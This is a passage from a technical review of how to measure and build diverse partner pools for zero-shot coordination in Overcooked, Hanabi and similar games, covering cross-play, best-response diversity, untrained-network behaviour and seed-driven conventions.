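Sarkar and colleagues give a mathematical reason for preferring partners with low cross-play. They rate a pool $D$ by how well its best member does with each partner that might turn up:

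$$S(D) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim D_{\text{test}}}\Big[\max_{\pi^* \in D} J(\pi^*, \pi)\Big].$$

Now add a new policy to the pool. Suppose that it scores $a$ with its own copy, and that the best score any existing member gets with it is $b$. If the partner that turns up is the new policy itself, which happens with probability $q$, the enlarged pool can score at least $a$, where the old one could manage only $b$. Hence

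$$S(D_{\text{new}}) - S(D) \geq q\,(a - b).$$

If a fifth of the cooks an agent will meet go anti-clockwise, adding an anti-clockwise cook to a clockwise pool raises $S$ by 0.2, on the scale where a successful pair scores 1, but adding another clockwise cook with a slightly different route does not raise $S$.

But $S$ rates the pool as a collection of possible teammates, whereas a test pool is meant to test the ego agent. A cook who only carries onions to the pots and another who only fetches dishes and delivers soup score well together because they do different jobs, while two copies of either would deliver nothing. Their high cross-play score makes one of them look redundant, but a tester needs both because they require opposite behaviour from the ego agent.

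### Sabotage and mixed play

Low cross-play scores can be just as misleading. If a training method rewards agents for scoring badly with earlier partners, the agents can learn to detect unfamiliar partners and deliberately play badly with them. In an example from Sarkar and colleagues, a cook begins by leaving a plate in an odd place. A copy of the cook picks the plate up, and the two then cook normally. If the plate stays where it is, the cook stops cooperating. This signal, which the researchers call a handshake, barely lowers the self-play score. Two agents that cook in the same way can therefore look incompatible. In the inequality above, such an agent has a large gap between its self-play and cross-play scores, but $q$ is close to 0 because people rarely behave like that.

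The researchers' remedy, mixed play, makes the signal unreliable. In the opening phase of each mixed-play game, the program picks the players' actions at random from self-play and cross-play. At a random moment it switches to self-play for the rest of the game, and the agent learns only from this part. An agent that finds the plate untouched may now be about to play with its own copy, so giving up would cost it points. Their full method, CoMeDi, trains each new convention $\pi_n$ to minimise

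$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_n) = -J(\pi_n, \pi_n) + \alpha J(\pi_n, \pi^*) - \beta J_M(\pi_n, \pi^*),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the earlier convention that works best with $\pi_n$, $J_M$ is the mixed-play score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each term.

They tested this in a game called Balance Beam, in which two players move along a line of five spaces and score by landing on the same one. Stepping off the line ends the game with a heavy penalty. The first convention they trained worked well with a hand-written partner biased toward moving right (1.368 points) and poorly with one biased toward moving left (0.384), so a useful second convention would work well with the left-biased partner.

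| Weight on mixed play ($\beta$) | Score with own copy | Score with first convention | Cross-play games in which a player steps off the line | Score with left-biased partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 1.384 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 1.232 |

The agent trained without mixed play differs most from the first convention in cross-play, but part of that difference comes from stepping off the line. The agent trained with a mixed-play weight of 0.5 works better with the left-biased partner. Too much mixed play also removes real differences. With a weight of 1, the new agent made the same moves as the first convention in 24% of their games together.

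Sarkar and colleagues also trained ego agents for coordination ring on pools built in different ways, and had the same 25 people play with each one. The agent whose pool came from action divergence averaged 2.24 points, the one from plain cross-play 2.48, and the one from cross-play with mixed play 3.68. Removing sabotage with mixed play made far more difference than replacing action divergence with cross-play. These were training pools, but saboteurs would also distort a test pool, because an ego agent would lose points for failing with partners it is unlikely to meet.

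### Different best responses

The onion carrier and the dish carrier differ in what they need from a teammate. One needs somebody to deliver soup and the other needs somebody to fill pots. Two cooks who take different but compatible routes need the same thing. Wang and colleagues turn this idea into a measure by training an approximate best response $\widehat{BR}(\pi_i)$ to each partner and calculating the diversity of these responses:

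$$\mathrm{BR\text{-}Div}(\{\pi_i\}) = \mathrm{PD}\big(\{\widehat{BR}(\pi_i)\}\big).$$

The formula uses the same determinant as before, but each vector now counts the events that the best response causes while playing with its partner. Partner diversity is the determinant computed from the partners' own vectors.

Under best-response diversity, a pool of test partners is ideal if the best responses to them cover every best response that a reasonable partner could require. A partner is reasonable if it can reach a minimum score with its own best response. This excludes partners that sabotage every game, but not those that sabotage games only with strangers, because they score well with a teammate that knows the handshake they use to recognise each other. Best-response diversity therefore needs protection against sabotage, just as cross-play does.

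The ideal pool is impossible to list, so ZSC-Eval approximates it by searching among trained candidates. There are about $2 \times 10^{21}$ ways to choose 15 partners from 176, so the program repeatedly draws subsets, with probability proportional to their determinant, and keeps the best one it finds.

To show that selecting for best-response diversity works better than selecting for partner diversity, Wang and colleagues reduced the event counts to two dimensions and plotted them. The partners selected for best-response diversity covered a wider range of behaviour. They also used the counter more often in coordination ring and delivered soup on both sides in another kitchen. However, these are qualitative comparisons of plots, and the researchers' check against results with people did not include a pool selected for partner diversity.

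Wang, Chuang and colleagues provide some evidence that the selection step may matter less than the supply of candidates. They tested four ego agents in coordination ring with one set of partners chosen for best-response diversity and two sets drawn at random. HSP, one of the training methods, gives its training partners hidden preferences for certain events.

| Training method of the ego agent | Partners selected for best-response diversity | First random set | Second random set |
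|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 26.2 | 30.8 | 33.8 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 36.6 | 38.1 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 46.5 | 36.1 |
| CooT | 38.3 | 46.0 | 47.3 |

Behaviour cloning comes last every time. The order of the other three changes, but the scores vary so much between training runs that the changes may be noise. All the candidates had learned with different hidden rewards, so even a random draw was probably quite varied. Careful selection might matter more if most candidates were near-copies.

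Counting events also brings back the problem of the ring-shaped kitchen. Clockwise and anti-clockwise cooks need opposite responses, but both responses can produce the same event counts, and ZSC-Eval's measure would then be 0. The fault lies in how it describes the responses, and one can avoid it by comparing scores. For partners $i$ and $j$, let

$$\Delta_{ij} = J(BR(\pi_j), \pi_j) - J(BR(\pi_i), \pi_j).$$

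This is the number of points lost when a teammate trained for partner $i$ works with partner $j$. If each teammate has learned only its own partner's direction, the loss is 1 for the clockwise and anti-clockwise cooks. It is 0 for two cooks whose routes differ but don't clash, if the teammate can handle either route.

Wang, Chuang and colleagues compared their training and test partners in this way. Each partner scored well with the teammate trained for it, and poorly with teammates trained for partners in the other set. These scores are better evidence than their action divergences that the two sets needed different teammates.

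### Why low scores need a second check

A low score after such a swap may still mean either that the partners need different responses or that the trained teammate is so brittle that any small change in its partner lowers the score. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for testing how agents work with unfamiliar teammates, addresses this with two checks on its pool of scripted, trained and human-derived partners.

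For the first check, the researchers trained a best response to each partner for ten million steps and then paired every partner with every response. If every partner needs a different teammate, each should score high with its own response and low with the others. The scores broadly followed this pattern, but some partners also did well with responses trained for others, especially when the same kind of algorithm had produced both partners.

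The second check is whether the partners behave differently. The researchers recorded games between each partner and its best response, and trained a neural network to identify the pair from the sequence of observations and actions. They plotted the network's internal representation of each game. In coordination ring, where the network was trained on 48 games per pair, the games of different pairs mostly fell in separate regions. If two partners had needed different responses but produced indistinguishable games, the likely explanation would have been that the responses were brittle.

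Each check can catch an error that the other would miss. The classifier alone would separate two cooks who differ only in their routes, because it learns to use any difference between them. The score table shows whether one teammate can work with both. But both checks fail if the teammate trained for one route can't cope with the other. The table then shows low scores, the classifier tells the routes apart, and two partners with the same convention pass as different. Training the teammates from a wider range of starting positions might reduce this risk, since in the OvercookedV2 experiments it removed many failures with new partners.

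Best responses are also hard to find. In the JaxAHT study, agents trained with many partners sometimes scored higher with a particular partner than an agent trained as a best response to that partner alone. The best response's score was then too low a standard, so the researchers used the highest score any agent had achieved with each partner as their estimate of what was possible.

### Choosing a measure

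A coordination test needs partners with different best responses because it tests whether the ego agent can play the way each partner requires. The most direct way to measure how much the best responses differ is to train one for each partner, swap them between partners, and see how many points are lost, after checking for sabotage and brittle teammates. For a pool of 30 partners, this takes 30 extra training runs and 900 pairings.

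The other measures take less work. Cross-play needs no extra training and shows which partners play badly together, though the tester must then find out why. From event counts, the tester can see what kinds of partner a pool lacks, such as a cook who passes food across the counter. Action divergence doesn't require complete games. If it is near 0 in every state that the partners are likely to reach, they are near-copies and will need the same response. Partners with high divergence may still need the same response, so the tester has to look further.

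## How differently untrained networks behave

How differently untrained networks behave depends mainly on the size of the weights in their last layer, and on whether the program draws an action at random from the network's probabilities or always takes the most probable one. Wang and colleagues did not measure these differences, but we can work out much about them from how the networks choose actions.

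### From random weights to actions

A policy network passes a description of the kitchen through several layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The last layer produces one score $z_a$ for each action $a$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

Suppose the score for "interact" is 2 and the other five scores are 0. The network then gives "interact" a probability of 60% and each other action 8%. If we divide all the scores by 100, "interact" is still the most probable action, but its probability falls to 16.9%, against 16.6% for each of the others. A player who draws actions from the second set of probabilities chooses almost uniformly at random.

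### Why the probabilities start out almost equal

Designers often make the first scores small because it helps training. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robot-control tasks to see which design choices mattered. Smaller weights in the policy's last layer made its first actions almost independent of what the agent observed. This change alone raised performance on Humanoid, one of the two hardest tasks, by 66%. They recommend making these weights 100 times smaller and note that publications rarely mention how the policy was initialised.

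Those agents chose continuous quantities, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a game with six separate actions. But the same practice is common in code for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the training algorithm used by both Wang and colleagues and Xue and colleagues. According to ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), OpenAI's official PPO code scales the last policy layer by 0.01 and the hidden layers by about 1.4, and several popular libraries match that code closely. One of those libraries, Stable-Baselines3, uses the same values for games with separate actions too (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.policies*).

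The library's settings limit how uneven the action probabilities can be. For inputs other than images, the default network has 64 units in its last hidden layer, each with an output between −1 and 1, so the vector of outputs has a length of at most 8. The last layer starts with perpendicular weight vectors of length 0.01 and no constant terms, so the vector of six scores has a length of at most 0.08. Every action therefore has a probability between 15.5% and 17.9%, in every state and for every seed. Over random draws of the last layer, each score has a standard deviation of at most 0.01.

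### How small the differences are

From the size of the scores we can calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence of a pool of untrained partners. Suppose there are $K$ actions, and that the scores are independent, with mean 0 and a small standard deviation $s$. Then

$$p_a \approx \frac{1}{K}\,(1 + z_a - \bar z),$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of the network's $K$ scores. Substituting this into the formula for entropy, here with natural logarithms, gives

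$$H(p) \approx \ln K - \frac{1}{2K}\sum_a (z_a - \bar z)^2.$$

The sum has an expected value of $(K-1)s^2$, so the average entropy of a partner is $\ln K - \frac{s^2}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)$. In a large pool, no action comes out ahead on average. The average policy is therefore uniform, with an entropy of $\ln K$. The divergence is the difference between the two:

$$\mathrm{JSD} \approx \frac{s^2}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

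With six actions and $s = 0.01$, this comes to about 0.00004 nats, or 0.00006 bits, out of a maximum of 2.58 bits. In a pool of $N$ partners, the expected divergence is multiplied by $1 - 1/N$, which gives about 0.00003 nats for a pool of five.

A difference this small is almost impossible to notice during play. An observer who knew the exact action probabilities of two such networks could watch one of them play a 400-step game and compare how probable each chosen action was under the two networks. The log of the ratio between these probabilities would point towards the right network by an average of $s^2(1 - 1/K)$, or 0.00008, per step, with a variance twice as large. After a whole game, the observer would name the right network about 55% of the time. Reaching 95% would take about 160 games. An ego agent, which doesn't know the probabilities in advance, would do worse.

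Event counts could easily make untrained partners look more different than they are. A partner that picks actions at random presses "interact" about 67 times in 400 steps, give or take 7 or 8. Even if a network scored the actions the same way in every state, its particular weights would typically change the expected count by only 0.6. Two untrained partners could therefore have visibly different counts after one game each, just as one partner could across two games.

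Such a partner also cannot cook, except by accident. A player who picks each of six actions with equal probability completes a given ten-action sequence with probability $6^{-10}$, or about 1 in 60 million. The sequence could start at 391 points in a 400-step game, so we would expect to see it once in about 155,000 games. Success is more likely than this because many different sequences can achieve the same result, but soup requires a long chain of steps in the right order.

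An untrained partner that samples its actions can complete shorter tasks now and then, such as passing an onion, although another action may undo the pass. If an onion dispenser is on one side of the player and a counter on the other, the pass takes four actions: turn to the dispenser, interact, turn to the counter, interact. The probability of that sequence is 1 in 1,296 from any given step, and it rises if we allow for wasted actions in between.

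### Always taking the highest-scoring action

The same networks look very different from one another if the program always takes the action with the highest score. Stable-Baselines3 samples actions by default, but a tester can turn sampling off with one setting. Multiplying every score by 0.01 doesn't change which is highest, so a small last layer no longer hides the differences between networks.

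If the scores are independent, each of the six actions is equally likely to be a network's highest-scoring action in a given state. The average policy of a large pool is still uniform, with an entropy of 2.58 bits, but each partner's policy now has an entropy of 0. The divergence therefore rises from almost zero to its maximum, with no change in the weights.

| How the partner chooses | Standard deviation of the scores | Divergence of a large pool (calculated) |
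|---|---|---|
| Samples from the probabilities | 0.01 | 0.00006 bits |
| Samples from the probabilities | 0.1 | 0.006 bits |
| Samples from the probabilities | 1 | about 0.45 bits |
| Takes the highest-scoring action | any | 2.58 bits |

This diversity is less useful than it looks, because each partner may do much the same thing in every situation. An image network that picks the highest-scoring class works like a policy that picks the highest-scoring action. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, gave photographs of cats and dogs to untrained image networks. One design used ReLU units, which output 0 for negative inputs, and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch of the image. Most networks of this design classed every photograph as a dog or every photograph as a cat. With smoother units and average pooling, the usual split was close to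 even. The researchers also found that extra layers strengthen an existing bias towards one class but don't create one.

*Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* gives a mathematical reason to expect an untrained network to choose the same action in similar situations. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) studied very wide untrained ReLU networks that sort strings of $n$ bits into two classes. They proved that the nearest string in the other class differs, on average, in at least $\sqrt{n/(2\pi \ln n)}$ bits, which is about 5 for a 1,000-bit input. If the bits are flipped at random, the number of flips needed to change the class grows in proportion to $n$. When the input marks a cook's position with a 1, moving the cook by one tile changes only two bits, so one step will often leave the choice of action unchanged.

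Not every random network behaves simply, however. Teney and Hartmann (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, found that simplicity depends on components such as ReLU units, layer normalisation and connections that skip layers. They could also build networks biased towards any chosen level of complexity. An untrained partner with a different design might change its action much more often from one state to the next.

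The closest evidence on movement comes from Adamczyk (2025), in *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies*, who studied networks that steer a point through open space without any sampling. If nearby positions lead to similar actions, the point keeps going roughly the way it started. Let $x_t$ be its position after $t$ steps and $c$ its first action. For the case where the environment itself doesn't magnify small differences in position, Adamczyk proved that

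$$|(x_t - x_0) - ct| \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta L_a L_\pi t^2.$$

Here $\delta$ is the maximum step length, $L_a$ limits how much a change in action can alter the next position, and $L_\pi$ limits how quickly the network's output can change with position. If the product of the three is 0.001 and the point moves 0.1 units per step, then after 20 steps it will have travelled about 2 units and will be within 0.2 units of a straight line. In simulations, networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units traced nearly straight paths and often failed to get through a narrow gap in a barrier.

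Adamczyk also points out that a fixed network gives no variety when every episode starts from the same place, as in the original Overcooked. If neither player samples its actions, a pair will repeat the same game, so recording ten games gives a tester no more information than recording one.

Suppose a pool has six untrained partners, and each favours a different one of the six actions in every state. Four of them walk up, down, left or right until something blocks them, and then keep pushing against it. The fifth stands still, and the sixth presses "interact" at whatever is in front of it. The pool's action diversity is as high as possible, but none of the partners makes soup. In the asymmetric advantages layout, where the players have separate rooms, the best response to each of the six is nearly the same, which is to cook alone.

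In a ring-shaped kitchen, where the partner gets stuck determines which routes stay open. The ego agent may need to walk in a different direction depending on whether the partner blocks the left or right side of the corridor. A pool of such partners can test whether the agent finds its way round an obstacle, but not whether it can follow a convention.

### What changes the result

Larger initial weights make sampled partners more distinct. If Stable-Baselines3 didn't shrink the last layer, the scores in its default network could have a standard deviation of up to 1, and the divergence of a large pool could reach about 0.45 bits. (The small-score formula overestimates this as 0.6 bits.) With scores that large, a partner might take its most likely action 40% of the time, and two partners would drift to different parts of the kitchen.

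They still wouldn't be better at cooking on average. For a random network, the expected probability of any given action is 1/6, whatever the size of the weights. If the scores in different states were independent, the expected probability of a given ten-action sequence would still be $6^{-10}$. In practice, a network's scores tend to be similar in similar states, which makes long runs of one action more likely and the varied sequences needed for cooking less likely.

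Memory matters most when the program takes the highest-scoring action. Without memory, a partner that is pushing against a wall receives the same input at every step until the other player changes something, so it keeps pushing. With memory, the network's internal state can change even when the kitchen doesn't, and a different action may then score highest. If the partner samples its actions and the last layer's weights are small, memory makes little difference, because the scores remain close to 0. The standard network that Strouse and colleagues used had a memory and also received its own previous action and reward as inputs. SB3-Contrib, an add-on to Stable-Baselines3, has a version of PPO with memory that extends the same policy class and keeps its initialisation option (*Source code for sb3_contrib.common.recurrent.policies*).

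Some programs also use action masking, which rules out actions that are impossible or pointless in the current state. The version in SB3-Contrib also starts with small output weights, so an untrained partner would choose almost evenly among the remaining actions. If three remain at each step, the probability of a given ten-action sequence rises from 1 in 60 million to 1 in 59,000. The partner would seem more capable, but only because of the mask, which is the same for every seed. A mask could also stop partners that take the highest-scoring action from pushing against walls, though they might walk back and forth instead.

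Some evidence suggests that random weights can be a good source of diversity once training begins. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) trained several sets of outputs to estimate the value of each action, starting from different random weights. They were surprised that these starting differences were enough to keep the estimates diverse in new states. One explanation they suggest is that each set of outputs learns from its own earlier estimates, so small differences can grow. This process requires training, so it doesn't apply to untrained partners.

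### How the partners in the two studies probably chose

When describing their untrained test partners, neither Strouse and colleagues nor Xue and colleagues say whether the partners sampled their actions. The scores in Xue and colleagues' MAZE study suggest that theirs did. In forced coordination, both players are needed to make a soup, so a partner that pushed against one wall all game could never help. Yet agents trained by every method occasionally made a soup with the untrained partner, as we would expect from sampling. Xue and colleagues also define their objective with both players drawing actions from their policies. Because they trained with PPO, their networks may well have started with small weights in the last layer. The untrained partner would then have been practically a uniform random player, and another seed would have made no noticeable difference.

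Strouse and colleagues used a different training algorithm, V-MPO, so the usual PPO settings don't indicate their networks' initial weights. Still, the overlap between their training and test partners matters however the untrained networks chose actions. If the networks sampled from nearly equal probabilities, the training and test partners behaved almost identically. If they took the highest-scoring action, each may have had one favourite action in most states, since the standard network combined ReLU units with max pooling, the design that produced a strong bias in the cat and dog experiment. With six equally likely favourites, 32 training partners would have a 98% chance of including all of them. Each of the five test partners would then have shared its favourite with at least one training partner.

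## Whether training runs with different seeds learn different ways of playing

Untrained networks that sample their actions often behave almost identically, but training can turn small differences between them into large ones. In a cooking game, two agents trained from different seeds may learn to walk round the kitchen in opposite directions, or they may both learn the same route. We can predict how varied a pool of trained agents will be by treating each seed as a random draw from the conventions that the learning method tends to reach in that game.

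### How many conventions a few seeds will find

Suppose a method reaches convention $i$ with probability $p_i$, and separate runs don't influence each other. A pool of $n$ seeds misses that convention with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, so the expected number of conventions in the pool is

$$\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right].$$

If four conventions are equally likely, four seeds cover $4(1-0.75^4) \approx 2.73$ of them on average. The most common result is three conventions, which happens 56% of the time, while all four turn up only 9% of the time. If one convention has a probability of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, four seeds cover 2.02 conventions on average, almost certainly the common one plus about one of the three rare ones.

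Finding a rare convention takes many seeds. If each training run has a 0.1 probability of learning a particular convention, a pool needs 29 seeds for a 95% chance of including it, because 29 is the smallest $n$ for which $0.9^n \leq 0.05$. A 95% chance of including all three rare conventions takes 39 seeds.

Self-play has zero probability of learning some workable conventions. In the lever game of Hu and colleagues, for example, it never settles on the 0.9 lever, so running more seeds will not produce a partner that pulls it.

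In a simple case, cross-play scores indicate how evenly the runs are spread. Suppose two agents earn the full self-play score if they share a convention and nothing if they don't. Two random seeds share a convention with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$, so

$$\frac{\overline{XP}}{\overline{SP}} \approx \sum_i p_i^2.$$

One divided by this ratio is the number of equally likely conventions that would give the same ratio. This number is 4 for the even split above and only 1.9 for the uneven one, although the method can reach four conventions in both cases.

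### Four seeds and four meeting points

Teiletche and colleagues ran an experiment that closely matches this arithmetic. Two agents move around a plane with four landmarks spaced evenly on a circle, and they earn a reward only if they meet at a landmark. The researchers trained five batches of four self-play agents, each agent from a different seed. Every agent then played 20 games with a copy of itself.

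A batch covered 2.8 of the four landmarks on average, if we count only the landmark each agent used most often. One batch covered all four and three batches covered three. In the remaining batch, all four agents preferred the western landmark. The researchers call this mode collapse, meaning that the runs converge on a few of the possible solutions.

But four independent draws from four equally likely landmarks would give almost the same average, 2.73. The totals don't show a clear favourite either. Of the 20 agents, seven preferred west, six south, four east and three north, and chance alone would produce differences at least this large more than half the time. The batch that always chose west is more surprising. Four seeds would all agree one time in 64 if the landmarks were equally likely, so the chance of seeing this at least once in five batches is about 8%, which is weak evidence that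 the runs tend to converge. Even if the runs are independent, a tester can end up with four partners that are essentially the same.

Seven of the 20 agents met their copies at two different landmarks over the 20 games. If we count every landmark that any agent in a batch used, the average rises to 3.2 landmarks per batch, and the batch that preferred west used two.

Teiletche and colleagues repeated the exercise in an Overcooked kitchen, again with 20 self-play agents in five batches. They recorded how each pair divided its actions among the steps of making soup. The last column below gives the calculated shares that a pair would have if it finished every soup, with three onions in each.

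| Step | Average share | Range over 20 agents | Share if every soup is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch an onion | 44% | 34–58% | 30% |
| Put an onion in a pot | 36% | 28–45% | 30% |
| Start the pot | 6% | 0–12% | 10% |
| Fetch a dish | 10% | 4–13% | 10% |
| Scoop the soup | 3% | 0–11% | 10% |
| Serve the soup | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The researchers again see mode collapse, because the agents mostly handle onions and rarely deal with finished soup. But any pair that makes onion soup has to spend most of these steps on onions. The serving figure is more telling, because it rounds to zero for all 20 agents. Eight of them hardly ever started a pot. These agents may look alike because they hadn't finished learning the task, and more training might have revealed differences.

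The shares also combine the actions of both players. If the first player carries the onions in one run and the second player carries them in another, the totals are the same. The table therefore can't show whether the players divided the work differently across seeds.

The pool of self-play agents lacked a kind of partner that the ego agents needed in training. Ego agents trained with this pool never put an onion in a pot when the researchers tested them with new partners, so they scored zero with the two test partners that only fetched dishes and served soup.

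### Games in which different seeds lead to different conventions

Hanabi, a cooperative card game, has many more equally good conventions than a kitchen with two directions. Players build five stacks of cards, one per colour, in order from one to five, and a perfect game scores 25. They can see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on hints. Agents that train together can give a hint almost any meaning. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), the hint "blue" means that the partner should play the first card from the left.

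Suppose each run learns a code that matches each of the five colours to a different one of the five cards in the partner's hand. There are 120 such codes, all equally good. If they are also equally likely, two runs will agree one time in 120, and ten seeds will produce 9.6 different codes on average, so nearly every partner in the pool will be different.

How far the agents differ also depends on the learning method. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) gives results for two methods in three-player Hanabi, with ten seeds each. Agents trained by Other-Play averaged 23.98 points with copies of themselves, but only 17.36 in teams drawn from three different runs. Other-Play shuffles the colours during training, so arbitrary colour codes can't explain this gap. The runs presumably differed in other conventions, such as whether a hint means "play this card" or "keep it". Off-belief learning trains agents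 to rely on what a hint literally reveals, and its agents averaged 20.52 with copies of themselves and 20.41 with each other. A test pool of ten off-belief agents would therefore be much less varied than one of ten Other-Play agents.

Hidden information has a similar effect in Overcooked. In some of the new kitchens that Gessler and colleagues designed, only one player can see which soup to make, and a wrong delivery loses points. Self-play agents learned signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter, that agents from other runs couldn't interpret. In one of these kitchens, ten agents averaged 145 points when paired with copies of themselves and −81 when paired with each other.

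*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* gives more direct evidence that seeds can lead to different conventions in the original kitchens. The researchers trained partners by self-play on many generated kitchens, varying the seed. They then checked what each partner does in the coordination ring when it stands in the bottom left corner, facing up and holding an onion. Some preferred to move up, which starts a clockwise circuit, and others preferred to move right, which starts an anti-clockwise one. This is only one chosen situation, but it shows the disagreement itself rather than just a low score.

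The same researchers also used a foraging game with two goals, in which two agents earn a reward only when both stand on the same goal. Self-play agents that had trained with many goal positions still did well when the goals were in new places, but their scores fell when they played with agents from other seeds. Unfamiliar situations are therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, and some pairs probably headed for different goals.

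### Low scores without different conventions

In the original Overcooked kitchens, unfamiliar situations explain much of the performance gap between self-play and cross-play. An agent that always finds the dishes in one place may stall when a new partner leaves a dish somewhere else, even if the two otherwise play the same way.

Gessler and colleagues tested this explanation by changing where training games start. They paired all ten of their agents with one another, recorded the games and saved every tenth state. Each agent then continued training with a copy of itself, with each game starting from a randomly chosen saved state. The researchers repeated this ten times without increasing the total amount of training.

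The table below shows their results beside figures from *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity*, which measured the action divergence of eight Fictitious Co-Play partners in each kitchen. Those partners come from self-play runs with different seeds.

| Kitchen | Action divergence of eight partners | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Gap | Gap after training from varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
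| Asymmetric advantages | 0.242 | 278 | 278 | 0 | 1 |
| Cramped room | 0.261 | 259 | 257 | 2 | 4 |
| Forced coordination | 0.281 | 199 | 138 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter circuit | 0.377 | 163 | 59 | 104 | 44 |
| Coordination ring | 0.384 | 214 | 96 | 118 | 71 |

In forced coordination, varied starting states nearly close the gap. Most of the low scores there came from agents that couldn't handle unfamiliar states, so the ten seeds hadn't produced ten incompatible ways of playing. A substantial gap remains in the two ring-shaped kitchens, possibly because the agents try to go around the ring in conflicting directions.

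Cross-play scores are easy to misread, as Coordination Ring shows. The ratio of cross-play to self-play there is 0.45, which by the formula above corresponds to about 2.2 equally likely conventions, close to the two expected if half the cooks go each way. After training from varied starts, the ratio is 0.74, which corresponds to only 1.4 conventions. The agents may have learned to follow either direction, or much of the original gap may have had nothing to do with direction. The procedure may also have made the agents more alike, since all ten started from the same collection of saved states. The scores alone can't separate these explanations.

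Varied starts helped much less in the kitchens with a hidden recipe. In the kitchen where cross-play had averaged −81, the average rose only to −55, and the gap remained above 200 points. The agents there needed a shared code, and they couldn't learn which code a stranger was using by practising in more situations.

Across the five kitchens in the table, the gap is larger where partners' actions diverge more, without exception. That suggests a real connection, although five kitchens is a small sample and the two studies trained different agents. But divergence is far from zero even in asymmetric advantages, where agents from different seeds play as well together as with their own copies, so some of the measured divergence comes from differences that don't matter to a teammate.

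One reason may be how the researchers sampled the states. They combined games from all eight partners and checked what each partner would do in every state. Most of those states came from another partner's games, and an agent may act oddly in a state it would never reach by itself. If some of the eight partners were only partly trained, differences in skill would also add to the figure.

### How seed-varied pools compare with pools built for diversity

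The same study measured partners from MEP and CoMeDi, two methods designed to make partners different. The action divergence, averaged over the five kitchens, was 0.309 for the Fictitious Co-Play partners, 0.336 for MEP and 0.429 for CoMeDi. By this measure, varying the seed produced almost as much diversity as MEP did.

If these figures are in bits, eight partners with fixed preferences would produce the 0.309 figure by splitting four against four in 31% of states and agreeing in the rest. The calculated figure for untrained networks that sample their actions and have small weights in the last layer was about 0.00006 bits, so training may increase the differences several thousandfold.

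Across all kitchens, the lowest divergence between any two partners in the same pool was 0.067 for Fictitious Co-Play, 0.079 for CoMeDi and 0.005 for MEP. The MEP figure comes from the forced coordination kitchen, where two of its eight partners were nearly identical. MEP's overall divergence in that kitchen (0.200) was also lower than Fictitious Co-Play's (0.281). Rewarding diversity therefore doesn't guarantee that every partner in a pool is different, and in some kitchens ordinary seeds produce a more diverse pool.

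### Evidence that different seeds lead to similar behaviour

Wang and colleagues base their claim that self-play test partners resemble training partners on two plots, one for counter circuit and one for asymmetric advantages. Each plot reduces the event counts of several populations to two dimensions. The populations differed in seeds, training settings and network architectures, but covered similar areas of the plots.

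These plots compare whole populations. They show that a second population adds little to the first, but they don't show that the agents within a population are alike. If each population contains some clockwise and some anti-clockwise cooks, the two will look similar however much their members differ, as we should expect when both are samples from the same set of conventions. Plots of event counts may also miss clashing directions, which matter in counter circuit. Wang and colleagues trained these populations with MEP, so the result isn't a direct test of plain self-play with different seeds.

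Judging by the plots, a tester who generates new partners with the ego agent's own training method gets new individuals but probably few new conventions. Changing the network architecture may not help much either. Wolski and colleagues' 11 implementations of Other-Play, which varied the architecture among other things, were no harder a cross-play test than new seeds. But Strouse and colleagues' ego agent did better with the human proxy when the fully trained agents it had trained with varied in architecture, so the effect probably depends on the method and the game.

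Wang and colleagues also found that Fictitious Co-Play did no better when trained with 36 partners instead of 24. They attribute this to the method having no mechanism that promotes diversity. A similar explanation follows from the coverage arithmetic, since later seeds mostly repeat conventions that earlier ones have found. But the ego agent's training time rose only from 80 million steps to 100 million, so it had about a sixth less practice with each partner, which could have hidden a small benefit from the larger population.

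Training runs with different seeds agreed more clearly in a study of self-driving cars. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy to imitate people in one city, then adapted it to another city through self-play in a simulator. They repeated the adaptation with five seeds and paired the resulting drivers in every combination. Over 48 comparisons, covering three pairs of cities and many stages of training, the share of cars that reached their goals differed by at most half a percentage point between self-play and cross-play.

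The researchers credit the imitation policy. Every run started from it, and a penalty discouraged the policy from moving far away. Only the part of the network that estimates future rewards started from random weights, so the experiment provides little evidence about randomly initialised policies. The map also specifies the direction of traffic, so the drivers did not have to settle the most obvious convention themselves. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues also trained some drivers from scratch, but they did not report cross-play for them, so the explanation remains untested.

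Reaching a goal is also a weak test of coordination. After adaptation from Boston to Singapore, 7.7% of cars failed to reach their goals, mostly because they ran out of time, and only 0.7% failed after a collision. The simulator let cars continue after colliding, so a car could hit another and still count as a success. A separate score for realistic driving, which takes collisions into account, was also almost the same in self-play and cross-play. The drivers were probably compatible, but the test offered few chances to detect any incompatibility.

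### Why the results differ between games

Much of the difference between these studies comes from how many equally good conventions each game or layout allows. In Hanabi there are many ways to assign meanings to hints, and two runs rarely learn the same one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, players can go around in either of two directions. In asymmetric advantages, where the players can't collide, there may be little to agree on.

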